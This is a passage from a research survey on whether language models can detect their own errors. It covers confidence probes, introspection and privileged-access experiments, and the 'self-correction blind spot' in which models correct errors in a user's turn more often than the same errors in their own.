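Gemma's stated confidence was a slightly worse predictor of whether its answer was right (AUROC 0.71) than the average log-probability of the answer tokens (0.75), so some of what the rating adds must be noise or bias. Kumaran and colleagues note that people, too, tend to grow more confident in an option after choosing it. The ratings were also not very stable, correlating at 0.63 when the model rated the same answers under two different prompts.

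The last stage, turning confidence into a number, adds another distortion. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied how two models with 3 billion parameters rate their confidence from 0 to 99. They selected cases where a model rated its own wrong answer highly but gave a much lower rating when the correct answer replaced it in the assistant's turn. They traced the inflated ratings to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and late layers, that act at the token where the model outputs the number. Steering the top ten components reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on one set of questions from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama-3.2-3B.

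This made the ratings less inflated, but may not have made them better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A model that gave every answer a rating equal to its overall accuracy would have no gap between confidence and accuracy, but its ratings wouldn't show which answers were right. Other evidence suggests that stated ratings leave out some of the information in a model's activations. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes on the activations of open models gave better confidence estimates than the models' stated confidence in all three subject areas tested. The probes worked best in intermediate layers and often did worse near the end of the network.

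### Other models and tasks

The newline had the same role when Gemma rated its answers from 0 to 100, and when it answered mathematics problems or multiple-choice exam questions. It had that role in Qwen 2.5 7B too, although steering had a weaker effect there.

Results were mixed for Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before it answers. Patching and swapping the newline activation changed its ratings, but noising it did not. Probes could read the rating from many tokens in the written reasoning, most clearly from the last one, so the final colon could probably get the information from the reasoning instead of the newline. A reasoning model may evaluate its answer repeatedly while working towards it. Magistral was also hard to test because it rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain".

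### From confidence to catching errors

In a follow-up, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the signal at the newline also helps a model detect its errors. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions under greedy decoding and rated its confidence in each answer. It then received each answer again and judged it with a single letter, Y or N. Finally, it received the question, its answer and its verdict, and answered the question again.

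Gemma's first answers were right 75.5% of the time. It accepted 98% of the right ones, but also 68% of the wrong ones. A common measure of this ability is

$$d' = z(\text{right answers accepted}) - z(\text{wrong answers accepted})$$

where *z* converts a proportion into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that accepts right and wrong answers equally often scores zero, however lenient it is. Gemma scored 1.67, so it could tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but it rarely answered N. When it did, it was usually correct to.

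After the last step, accuracy rose to 79.2%. The researchers argue that, because greedy decoding involves no randomness, the gain must come from an evaluation that ranks the possible answers differently. A simpler explanation for part of the gain may be that the model could reason in writing the second time. The instructions for the first answer forbade reasoning, while the second answers were usually longer and often included some.

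The stronger evidence comes from predicting the model's behaviour. Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on the newline activations at layer 30 and compared them with all of the model's observable outputs, such as log-probabilities and stated confidence. The table gives the AUROCs.

| What the predictor had to predict | Outward measures combined | Probe at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict, all answers | 0.91 | 0.99 |
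| Verdict, wrong answers only | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Whether the model changed a wrong answer | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Whether the changed answer was right | 0.48 | 0.61 |

Among wrong answers, log-probabilities predicted Gemma's verdict barely better than chance (0.53), so they cannot explain which errors it flagged. The probe could predict this from activations that preceded the verification instruction, so the verdict was largely settled before the model reached that instruction.

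The probe's score predicts Gemma's verdicts well, and although those verdicts miss most errors, the score also correlated at 0.46 with whether the answer was right. Its correlation with the answer's log-probability was only 0.21. Even if log-probability tracked correctness perfectly, it could account for less than half of that 0.46 in a linear model. The newline therefore seems to hold information about correctness that the raw probabilities lack, which is the main requirement of a second-order account.

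The probe was much less successful at predicting which corrections would work. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time. Neither its stated confidence nor the strength of its verdict predicted which new answers would be right. The probe did only somewhat better than chance (0.61), in a test of just 856 cases. Kumaran and colleagues present this result as evidence that the model encodes whether it has the knowledge to fix a mistake, but in trivia the effect is too weak to be very useful in practice.

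The probe predicted successful corrections better on a task with fewer possible answers. Gemma decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the researchers analysed the cases it labelled "neutral". When the label was wrong and the model later changed it, the probe predicted whether the correction succeeded with an AUROC of 0.86, although a model that drops "neutral" has only two labels left. Probes trained on either task failed to predict successful corrections on the other, so there is no sign of a general signal for errors the model can fix. For verdicts, the probe trained on the sentence task reached 0.93 on trivia, but the one trained on trivia reached only 0.59 on the sentence task.

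### Is the signal about the answer or the question?

Like the probes on written reasoning, the probe at the newline might partly detect how hard a question is. Most of the interventions don't rule this out. In the swap experiment, for instance, the donor had a different question as well as a different answer.

Kumaran and colleagues estimated Gemma's knowledge of each question by sampling 20 answers to it. The probe direction for predicting this knowledge was almost perpendicular to the one for verdicts. Contrary to their conclusion, this does not rule out that the signal is a proxy for difficulty, because two perpendicular directions can still give correlated scores if the activations vary in a correlated way.

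The experiment with deliberately wrong answers is more convincing. For 1,929 questions, another model wrote a plausible wrong answer, an obviously wrong one on the same topic, and one from an unrelated subject. Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible answers, 11% of the obviously wrong ones and 2% of the unrelated ones. The questions were the same each time, so the differences must come from the answers. The probe also predicted Gemma's verdicts within each set, with AUROCs of at least 0.98.

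On the same set of questions, Gemma accepted 59% of its own wrong answers. This need not be favouritism, because its own errors occurred on questions that were hard for it, while the foils covered all of the questions, including the many it could answer. It rejected foils most easily on questions it could answer correctly. For the same reason, the high AUROCs for successful corrections with foils (0.81 to 0.86) may partly reflect how easy each question was for the model.

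### A signal that is sufficient but not necessary

The follow-up repeated the patching and noising experiments on Gemma's yes/no verdicts. Erasing the answer lowered *d′* from 1.17 to 0.09, so the model could no longer tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the newline at layer 30 recovered about 74% of the loss. The figure in the confidence experiment was 24%, but that measured the level of a rating, while the 74% measures the ability to separate right from wrong answers.

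Noising the newline alone had no effect on error detection at any layer, apparently because the model could get the same information from the last token of the answer. Noising that token at layer 27 lowered *d′* to 0.82, and noising both lowered it to 0.31. The newline can supply the evaluation, but the model does not depend on it. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern, and restoring its newline recovered about 70% of the loss.

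This result also calls for caution about the colon before the answer in the confidence study. If noising the newline can have no effect even though the newline carries the signal, then a lack of effect from noising the colon does not prove that the colon carries no signal. The steering and patching results at the colon are better evidence, because backup routes do not hide their effects in the same way.

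### Did the model mean to say it?

Besides judging whether an output is right, a model can judge whether it intended that output. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this on Anthropic's Claude models. Each prompt contained a sentence and asked the model to name the word that came to mind. Lindsey then filled in the assistant's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", that the model had not produced. The next message asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Claude Opus 4.1 typically said it was an accident.

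Lindsey then repeated the trials while adding a vector for the concept of bread to the model's activations at the sentence before the reply. The model often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. A vector for some other word did not have the same effect, which rules out a general disturbance as the cause. The bread vector also did not have this effect when Lindsey added it only after the reply, during the question about intent. The judgment evidently depends on what the network had represented before the word appeared, and not only on rereading the conversation.

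The effect peaked slightly past the middle of the network. It was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1, which newer Claude models have since replaced, and weaker in other models. The test used 50 sentence-word pairs, and another Claude model decided whether each reply disowned the word. A reply that first claimed the word and later backed away from it counted as accepting it, which makes the effect look somewhat larger. Lindsey describes the introspective abilities in the study as highly unreliable. In a separate test, Opus 4.1 noticed and named a concept planted in its activations about 20% of the time, but that figure does not measure the effect on filled-in words.

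Nobody has traced the mechanism. Lindsey reasons that some circuit must compare the output with the model's earlier prediction, and suggests that attention heads called concordance heads might do this, but the experiment did not locate any. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey later found that chat models fix the topic of a reply before its first token, but explicitly check for filled-in text only just before they have to report on it. This kind of judgment fits neither of the simple hypotheses about timing, because it relies on both an intention stored in advance and a comparison made on demand.

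*Can LLMs Introspect? (2026)* questions whether models in planted-concept experiments represent their own state or merely react to something irregular and then report it. The "bread" test is less open to this objection than the test where models must notice a planted concept, because only the matching concept made the model accept the word. However, it does not establish second-order confidence. The model seems to rely on its earlier prediction of the next word, which is the same signal that drives generation. This kind of check can expose words that someone else put in the model's turn, but it would not catch a mistake the model made under greedy decoding, because the model did predict that word.

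### Why trivia and arithmetic give different pictures

The small models in the arithmetic experiments judged solutions mostly by checking whether the written numbers matched, while Gemma's verdicts on trivia drew on knowledge of the subject. The difference may come from the tasks. A worked solution contains the result twice, so a model can get most verdicts right by comparing the two copies. A trivia answer appears only once, so the model has to compare it with knowledge stored in its weights.

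Timing may also matter. In the small models, the sum formed too late for the checking heads to use it. In Gemma, the evaluation was present at the newline by about layer 25 to 30, which left half of the network to turn it into a rating or verdict. The studies also differ in model size and in the source of the errors, so none of these explanations is certain.

Kumaran and colleagues identified the tokens and layers where the evaluation occurs, but not the attention heads or MLPs that compute it. They also did not test whether the same components help to produce the answer. They found that Gemma's verdict uses information that the probabilities of the chosen tokens did not contain. The little evidence they cite about components suggests that generation and evaluation share them. A 2025 study by Teplica and colleagues found that the same parts of a model contribute to its accuracy and to estimates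 of its uncertainty.

An evaluation can add information and still rely on the knowledge that produced the answer. Gemma's signal at the newline is based on both the question and the finished answer, which was not available during generation. This helped Gemma flag about a third of its errors. It accepted the rest, some of them presumably because its weights stored the wrong fact.

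## Whether a model knows its own errors better than an outsider does

Another model of similar ability might have caught as many of Gemma's errors by reading the same questions and answers. If a model uses information about its own processing to evaluate itself, it should judge its answers better than an equally capable observer who sees only the text.

The observer has to be equally capable because whether an answer is correct depends on facts about the world. A stronger model may know the capital of Australia, and would then judge the first model's answer better than the first model does, without any information about how that model reached it.

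### What counts as privileged access

Privileged access is the philosophical term for a way of knowing your own mental states that nobody else has. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hunger. You know you are hungry without looking for evidence, while other people have to infer it from your face or your words. Under the paper's definition, a language model has strict privileged access to a piece of information if its internal states encode the information and the model can use it, but an observer with only the input and output texts cannot reliably recover it.

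Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a model introspects only if its process for learning about its internal states is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can now correctly report a fever, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer. A model that infers something about itself by rereading its own answer has no privileged access if another model could infer the same thing from the same text. A model could still count as introspecting if a researcher could get the same information only by using a probe that takes more computation.

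A model can have private information without having a separate circuit for judging. *Can LLMs Introspect?* distinguishes privileged access from second-order computation, in which the network represents something about its own representations, for example that it produced an answer by guessing. This definition of "second-order" is stricter than the one in the confidence studies, which required only a partly independent signal. Reading hidden states is not enough to count as introspection, because every computation in a network does that, including the one that labels a film review as positive.

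### Asking the model and probing it

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters propose answers and then judge them. They showed the model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability the model gave to "True". They called this probability P(True), and many later studies use it as the standard form of self-evaluation.

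On trivia, arithmetic, word problems, story completion and code, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones, and larger models did better. The judgments also improved when the prompt included several of the model's other attempts at the question. But the models tended to find their own answers plausible, which made the task harder. They also had no way to tell their own text from text someone else had supplied, so the prompt gave them no reason to use private information.

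P(True) concerns a fact about the world. To ask about the model itself, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate, before answering a question, the probability that they would get it right. They called this P(IK), for "I know". They acknowledged that a model might instead learn how hard questions are in general. To check, they ran an early version of the test for privileged access, comparing two models of roughly equal ability with different training data. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. Models also predicted their own success slightly better when trained on their own record of successes than on the other model's.

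*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) compared P(True) with linear probes on the activations of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It found that information about correctness was concentrated at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table gives AUROCs for two of the models.

| Predictor of correctness | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, maths |
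|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), better of two versions | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Lowest output score among answer tokens | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The probes at the answer did much better than the models' own verdicts, especially on maths. But the probes had learned from labelled right and wrong answers, while the models received no such training for P(True). Some of the information was also available outside the hidden states. For Llama's maths answers, the lowest score among the answer tokens reached 0.89 without a probe.

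On trivia, a probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, did nearly as well as one at the answer. Much of what the probe detects on trivia must therefore concern the question, such as how obscure it is. On maths, the AUROC rose by at least 0.2 once the model had written an answer. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* also reports that probes gave better-calibrated confidence estimates after a solution than before it. The information added by the finished answer is also available to an outside reader.

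Probes trained on one kind of task transferred only to tasks that needed similar skills. Orgad and colleagues conclude that the models have several signals of correctness rather than a universal one.

### Hard for everyone or hard for this model

Most models will get an obscure question wrong, and any of them could predict the others' failures from its own difficulty. To find out whether a model has private information about its own errors, researchers have to separate what makes a question hard for all models from what makes it hard for that one.

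Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, did this with Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of a question and trained probes to predict whether a target model would answer correctly. One probe used the target's own activations, and others used those of the other two models or of a model built to produce text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a text's meaning. The premium gap is the advantage of the target's own activations:

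$$\Delta\text{AUC} = \text{AUC}_{\text{own}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{best outside}}$$

On the full sets of questions, the best outside probes matched the target model's own probe for all three models on maths and for two of the three on facts. Gemma's own probe did better on facts, but its activations were also usually the best outside predictor of the other models' success, so its advantage may come from better representations in general.

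Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this overlap was hiding any information a model has about its own errors that other models lack. They tested the same probes again, using only questions that just one of the two models got right. For all three models, the model's own probe now did better than every outside probe on all three factual datasets, but it still had no advantage on maths.

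A model's advantage over outsiders on factual questions is reliable but very small. When the researchers repeated the analysis with Qwen-3-32B as an additional outsider, the three smaller models kept an average advantage of 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC. For Gemma on trivia, the advantage of 0.034 closed 6.8% of the distance between the best outside probe and a perfect score, which implies that the outside probe scored about 0.50, no better than guessing, and Gemma's own probe scored about 0.53. The same calculation puts the models' own probes between about 0.50 and 0.57 across the factual datasets. At the best layer, the advantage was larger, at 0.03 to 0.08.

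The test also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. It uses questions that only one model gets right, so when the outside model is right, the target is wrong. A probe that learned to predict the target's success from the outside model's will therefore make mistakes on these questions. The gap is still evidence that models hold information specific to themselves, but some of that information may be in the outside model.

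The advantage on facts appeared between about a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network and grew in later layers. Ashuach and colleagues suggest it comes from retrieving stored facts, which differ from model to model. Difficulty in maths may depend more on the structure of the problem, which any model can detect.

These probes read only the question. On a maths problem that takes several steps, the model has not made any arithmetic slips at that point, so no probe could detect them. The maths result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model has private information about its working after writing it. Sun and colleagues' probes on three-digit addition, for example, read the activations just before the model wrote the answer.

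A question's difficulty for other models can predict a model's errors much better than the model's own activations can. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), a study of cases where models seem to know a word but fail to produce it, predicted each model's failures from how often five other models failed on the same item. The AUROCs were 0.86 to 0.93, compared with 0.58 to 0.72 for a probe on the model's own hidden states and 0.72 to 0.84 for P(True). A developer could not use this predictor on new questions, because counting the other models' failures requires the right answers. But the result shows that much of a model's apparent knowledge of its own errors could come from how difficult questions are for models in general.

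Comparing two answers to the same question controls for the question's difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does this for reasoning models that pass their hidden states through the same layers several times. Hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to predictions of correctness across questions once the baseline included difficulty, but they could still separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. This is better evidence that the activations carry information about a particular attempt, though another model that read the same reasoning might have detected the same mistake. A full test of privileged access would compare answers to the same question and also give an outside model the text to read.

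### Can models predict their own behaviour?

The best-known positive result comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked models questions about answers they had not yet given, such as "What would be the second character of your response?" Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model, or trained it further, on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They also fine-tuned other models on the same examples of that model's behaviour and tested all of them on new tasks.

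Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on the same facts, predicted Llama's behaviour with 31.8% accuracy. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so general ability cannot explain both results. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, so more data did not close the gap.

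In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling it how its behaviour had changed. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. The earlier layers would compute what the model would write, and the later layers would extract the second character of that output. This fits the models' failure to predict features of long outputs, such as the name of a story's protagonist, because the network could not compute a whole story before producing its first token.

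If the explanation is right, the self-advantage comes from reusing the computation that generates answers, so it does not support the idea of a separate circuit for judging. It would also help little with errors, because the simulation would repeat them. The study found no self-advantage on a task closer to quality control, which was to predict whether Llama would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama scored 74.5%, and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, scored 76.5%.

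*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) offers another explanation for a self-advantage. If similar models predict each other well, a model will predict itself best even without special access to its own states, because it is more similar to itself than to any other model. Binder and colleagues gave the models the same training facts but did not control for how similar the models were.

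To control for similarity, Song, Mahowald and Hu tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. They used pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model's direct preference is the difference in log-probability between the two sentences:

$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

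A model's stated preference, ΔMeta, is the difference in log-probability between the two possible replies to a question such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" If model *A* has privileged access, its stated preferences should correlate better with its own direct preferences than with those of a very similar model *B*.

Similar models predicted each other better than dissimilar ones, but a model had no additional advantage in predicting itself. The result was the same in a second experiment, where models chose the better next word in news articles, Wikipedia text, nonsense sentences and random strings of words.

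This experiment compares generation with judgment directly, because ΔDirect measures which sentence the model is more likely to write. The models chose the grammatical sentence well above chance by both methods, but the two preferences were only weakly correlated (0.25 at most). Song, Mahowald and Hu take this as a sign that models use different knowledge to produce sentences and to answer questions about them. The low correlations may exaggerate the separation, because the researchers left out the easy pairs on which nearly all models agreed. Rodriguez and colleagues also point out that log-probabilities depend on how common words are. Word frequency can differ even between two sentences that differ by one word.

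The two studies are compatible. Song, Mahowald and Hu did not train their models to report on themselves, so their result does not refute a self-advantage that appeared only after training. With correlations this low, a small self-advantage would also be hard to detect. Binder and colleagues did not test a nearly identical model. If a second fine-tuned copy of Llama, differing only in its random starting point, predicted the first copy as well as the first copy predicted itself, the evidence for privileged access would disappear.

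Later results are also split. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. Each model judged claims about the other as well as the other judged claims about itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped to predict its behaviour more than explanations from another model that had given the same answer. But all the outside explanations came from different model families, so similarity could again account for the advantage.

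### When the text already contains the answer

Apparent self-knowledge can also come from the prompt. Comşa and Shanahan concluded that a model could report its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. Song, Lederman and colleagues repeated the experiment with four GPT and Gemini models, asking them to write a sentence and then say whether their temperature was high or low. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always answered "high", and when asked for a "factual" one, they answered "low", whatever the real setting was. They did no better than chance, and no better than other models guessing from the same text.

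Temperature is a difficult test, however, because the setting never enters the network. It is applied to the output scores after the last layer, so a model can only infer it from the words that were produced. The network could contain a signal about correctness, so a model that can't identify its temperature may still be able to recognize its own errors.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel re-examine experiments in which researchers did ask models about their internal states. In one, a prompt contradicted a fact the model had learned, for example by stating that the capital of France is Rome. The experimenters measured how strongly the model's layers favoured each answer and sorted the results into three groups. After seeing some examples, the model had to predict the group for new cases. Singh and colleagues trained a simple probe on the same task but gave it only the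 input embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". These are the vectors that tokens have before the first layer, so they contain no information about how the model handled the contradiction.

| Label to predict | Llama 3 70B, model's own report | Llama 3 70B, probe on embeddings | Gemma 3 27B, model's own report | Gemma 3 27B, probe on embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the true answer | 46% | 50% | 48% | 57% |
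| Strength of the false answer | 54% | 55% | 42% | 50% |

The probe matched or beat the models' reports, possibly because both relied on simple properties of the names, such as how common they are. The models may still have used their internal states, but the experiment gives no reason to think so.

In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues used labels from a probe trained to recognise descriptions of unethical actions. Models could predict these labels from examples. When the researchers trained the probe on shuffled ethical labels instead, its output no longer matched any visible property of the text, although it was still a fixed function of the model's activations. The models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have scored by always giving the most common label.

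Singh and colleagues extended Lindsey's test of whether models can detect a concept planted in their activations. In some trials they planted nothing and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these trials as tampering with their activations. When "the prompt was manipulated" was added as a possible reply, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart. This fits the objection that the models merely react to something irregular. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models from the original study in this way.

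### Predicting faulty code from attribution graphs

Researchers can also look for signs of error in how information flows through a network. An attribution graph shows which internal features contributed to an output and how strongly they affected each other. To build one, researchers replace each MLP with an approximation made of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) built a graph for each line of code written by Gemma-2-2B. It described each graph's shape with statistics, such as how densely the nodes were connected and how many paths ran through a few central ones, and trained a classifier to predict from those statistics whether the line was correct.

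The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.80 on Python, 0.68 on Java and 0.72 on C++. None of the measures based on output probabilities or simpler summaries of the hidden states exceeded 0.60. But catching 95% of the faulty Python lines would also mean flagging 78% of the correct ones. A classifier trained on one language reached only 0.53 to 0.62 on another, which does not support the researchers' claim that errors have a universal structure.

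These results cannot establish that the model has privileged access to its own errors. The labels came from GPT-4o, which read the code without running it, so the classifier was predicting an outsider's judgment of the text. GPT-4o is much more capable than Gemma-2-2B, but the study includes no fairer comparison, such as a classifier trained on only the line of code or on another model's activations.

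He and colleagues also corrected an error by turning off one feature in Gemma's middle layers. The model had written a binary search, a method of finding an item in a sorted list, with a faulty line that could make the program run forever. With the feature off, it wrote the line correctly, which is evidence that the feature contributed to the error. The paper describes only this case in detail, so it is unclear how often such a repair would work.

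### Why a model may not use what a probe can read

A probe can find information that has no effect on the model's verdict. The researcher chooses the layer, supplies the correct labels and trains the probe to predict them. To use the same information, the model would need components that read it from the residual stream and pass the result to the verdict. Training may never have produced those components. The information may also appear too late in the network to affect the verdict, as the sum did in the small arithmetic models.

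In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer recovered the right value in 74% of the trials where the model had output a wrong one. The task had about 50 possible values, so chance would be about 2%. Orgad and colleagues similarly found questions where a probe could pick out the right answer among a model's attempts, although the model usually wrote a wrong one.

A model's verdicts can similarly miss information present in its activations. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) gave models reasoning with corrupted steps. A probe could detect the corruption from the activations, but the models' stated confidence depended mostly on whether the final output looked plausible. In *Not One Belief* (2026), Miao and Ungar found that the direction a probe uses to predict accuracy is almost perpendicular to the one behind a model's stated confidence, so changing one would have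 little direct effect on the other.

Kumaran and colleagues intervened on the confidence signal after Gemma's answers, but researchers have only trained probes to read most of the signals in this section. Even if a model uses a signal to judge its answer, an outsider may be able to get the same information. Kumaran and colleagues did not compare Gemma with an equally capable outsider.

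## The same text presented as the model's own or someone else's

A model may have the knowledge to catch an error but fail to use it when the error is in its own answer. To test this, researchers give a model the same text twice, once in the assistant's turn, where it looks like the model's own earlier output, and once in the user's turn. Because the words are identical, any difference in the response must come from the presentation, not from the text's style or the model's knowledge of the subject. However, moving the text between turns changes its place in the conversation, and sometimes what the model has to do next, as well as its apparent author.

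### The self-correction blind spot

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 open models without a stage of written reasoning. In one example, the user asks for the sum of 1 and 1. When the model's reply already begins with "The answer is 3." and the model can continue from there, it ends its turn without correcting the error. When that sentence is instead in the user's message, along with the question, the model replies that it is wrong and that the answer is 2.

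There were three test sets. The first has 286 trivial questions like this one. The second has 1,313 school-level word problems, with a mistake that GPT-4.1 inserted into the solution. The third has 448 harder mathematics problems, with genuine errors from solutions that language models had written. Tsui measures the blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's turn})}$$

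and sets it to zero if the model never recovers from errors in the user's turn. On the word problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 1.9% of the time when the error was in its own turn and 65.2% of the time when it was in the user's, a blind spot of 97%. The average over all models and test sets was 64.5%. The table shows how often the 14 models reached the right answer. Its middle column is for a variant in which the word "Wait" follows the error.

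| Test set | Error in the model's turn | Same, followed by "Wait" | Error in the user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| Word problems | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

Individual models differ widely from these averages. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B recovered from 0.4%. The ratio can make a modest gap look large. On the harder mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B had a blind spot of 89%, but it recovered from only 18% of the errors when they were in the user's turn.

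The effect also appears beyond small open models and mathematics. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a blind spot of 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 had one of 41.4%. Four open models had an average blind spot of 62.8% on puzzles that involve logic or tracking objects.

### What else changes with the turn

The model has to reply when the error is in the user's turn, but it can stop after an error in its own turn because nobody has asked whether the answer is right. The test therefore measures whether a model volunteers a correction, not whether it would judge the answer correct if asked. Success with the user's errors also doesn't require finding the mistake, because the model can ignore the wrong solution and solve the problem from scratch.

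*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the need to reply matters a great deal. A model had to say which of two numbers was even. The researchers then replaced its answer with the wrong one and asked for a final answer. The model changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, and its own original answer 8.8% of the time. Some prompts also included advice, which will have influenced these figures, but the model still often corrected an error in its own turn when the next message asked it to answer.

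*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that some recent models can sometimes tell that text in their turn is not theirs. They may therefore respond differently to a planted error than to one they made themselves, which is another weakness of tests that use planted errors.

### Errors the models made themselves

Tsui also tested natural errors, using wrong answers that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had given to mathematical and factual questions. By definition, the models had left these errors uncorrected in their own turn, so accuracy there is zero and the formula is uninformative. When the same answers appeared in the user's turn, the models corrected 4.3 to 10.8% of the errors, depending on the model and the source of the questions, in samples of 76 to 274 errors.

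Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. Some of the corrections may be luck, since a model that answers a question again will sometimes get it right, and Tsui did not compare these results with asking the question again without the wrong answer. Even when their own errors were presented as the user's, the models failed to correct at least 89% of them. Moving natural errors to the user's turn therefore leads models to correct far fewer of them than one might expect from the 64.5% figure.

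Models mostly make errors on questions they find hard, so many of the remaining failures probably reflect missing knowledge. When Tsui left out two sets of competition-level problems, the mathematics figures from one of the two sources rose from 6–10% to 10–13%. Planted errors avoid this problem, because a model that corrects an error in the user's turn has shown that it can find the right answer. But the size of the blind spot then depends on which errors the researcher chose to plant.

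### A direction for whose turn it is

To look for an internal cause, Tsui recorded the residual streams of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B at the last token of each planted error. The average difference between the two presentations is the conversational-role direction:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{\text{model's turn}} - h_i^{\text{user's turn}}\right)$$

From the middle layers on, the directions from the three test sets were more similar than expected by chance, so the direction does not depend much on the subject.

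Tsui then left the error in the model's turn and subtracted a multiple of *d* from the residual stream at that one token, in layer 13. This moves the internal state towards the one the model has when the text is the user's. Tsui derived *d* from the word problems and used the same direction for all three test sets. The table gives the share of correct final answers when the multiple was 3.

| Model and test set | No steering | Steered | Random direction | Error in the user's turn |
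|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, trivial questions | 13.6% | 48.6% | 0.0% | 79.7% |
| Llama, word problems | 1.9% | 25.8% | 1.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama, harder mathematics | 2.0% | 13.4% | 2.2% | 18.1% |
| Qwen, trivial questions | 55.9% | 63.3% | 59.8% | 68.2% |
| Qwen, word problems | 19.0% | 31.4% | 19.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen, harder mathematics | 14.1% | 20.5% | 14.5% | 57.6% |

Steering along this direction beat steering along a random one of the same size in every row except Qwen's trivial questions, where the blind spot was already small. This is good evidence that the direction influences whether the models correct an error, but it accounts for only part of the gap. On word problems, steering closed 38% of the distance to the user's-turn score in Llama and 18% in Qwen. Stronger steering raised Qwen's score on word problems to 60.8% but lowered Llama's score on trivial questions to 27.3%.

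The direction may represent something simpler than authorship. Under strong steering, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new assistant turn before it corrected the error, as if the preceding text were a user's message that needed a reply. Steering may work partly by making the model start a reply instead of stopping. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of a turn's role from that of its position, and makes claims only about conversational role.

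An earlier study, *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024), found a direction more closely connected with authorship by comparing activations for text by the model with those for text by people. Removing this direction at layer 16 made the model claim authorship 50 to 60% less often, whether or not it had written the text. The study doesn't show that the direction affects the model's judgment of quality.

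### Why "Wait" helps

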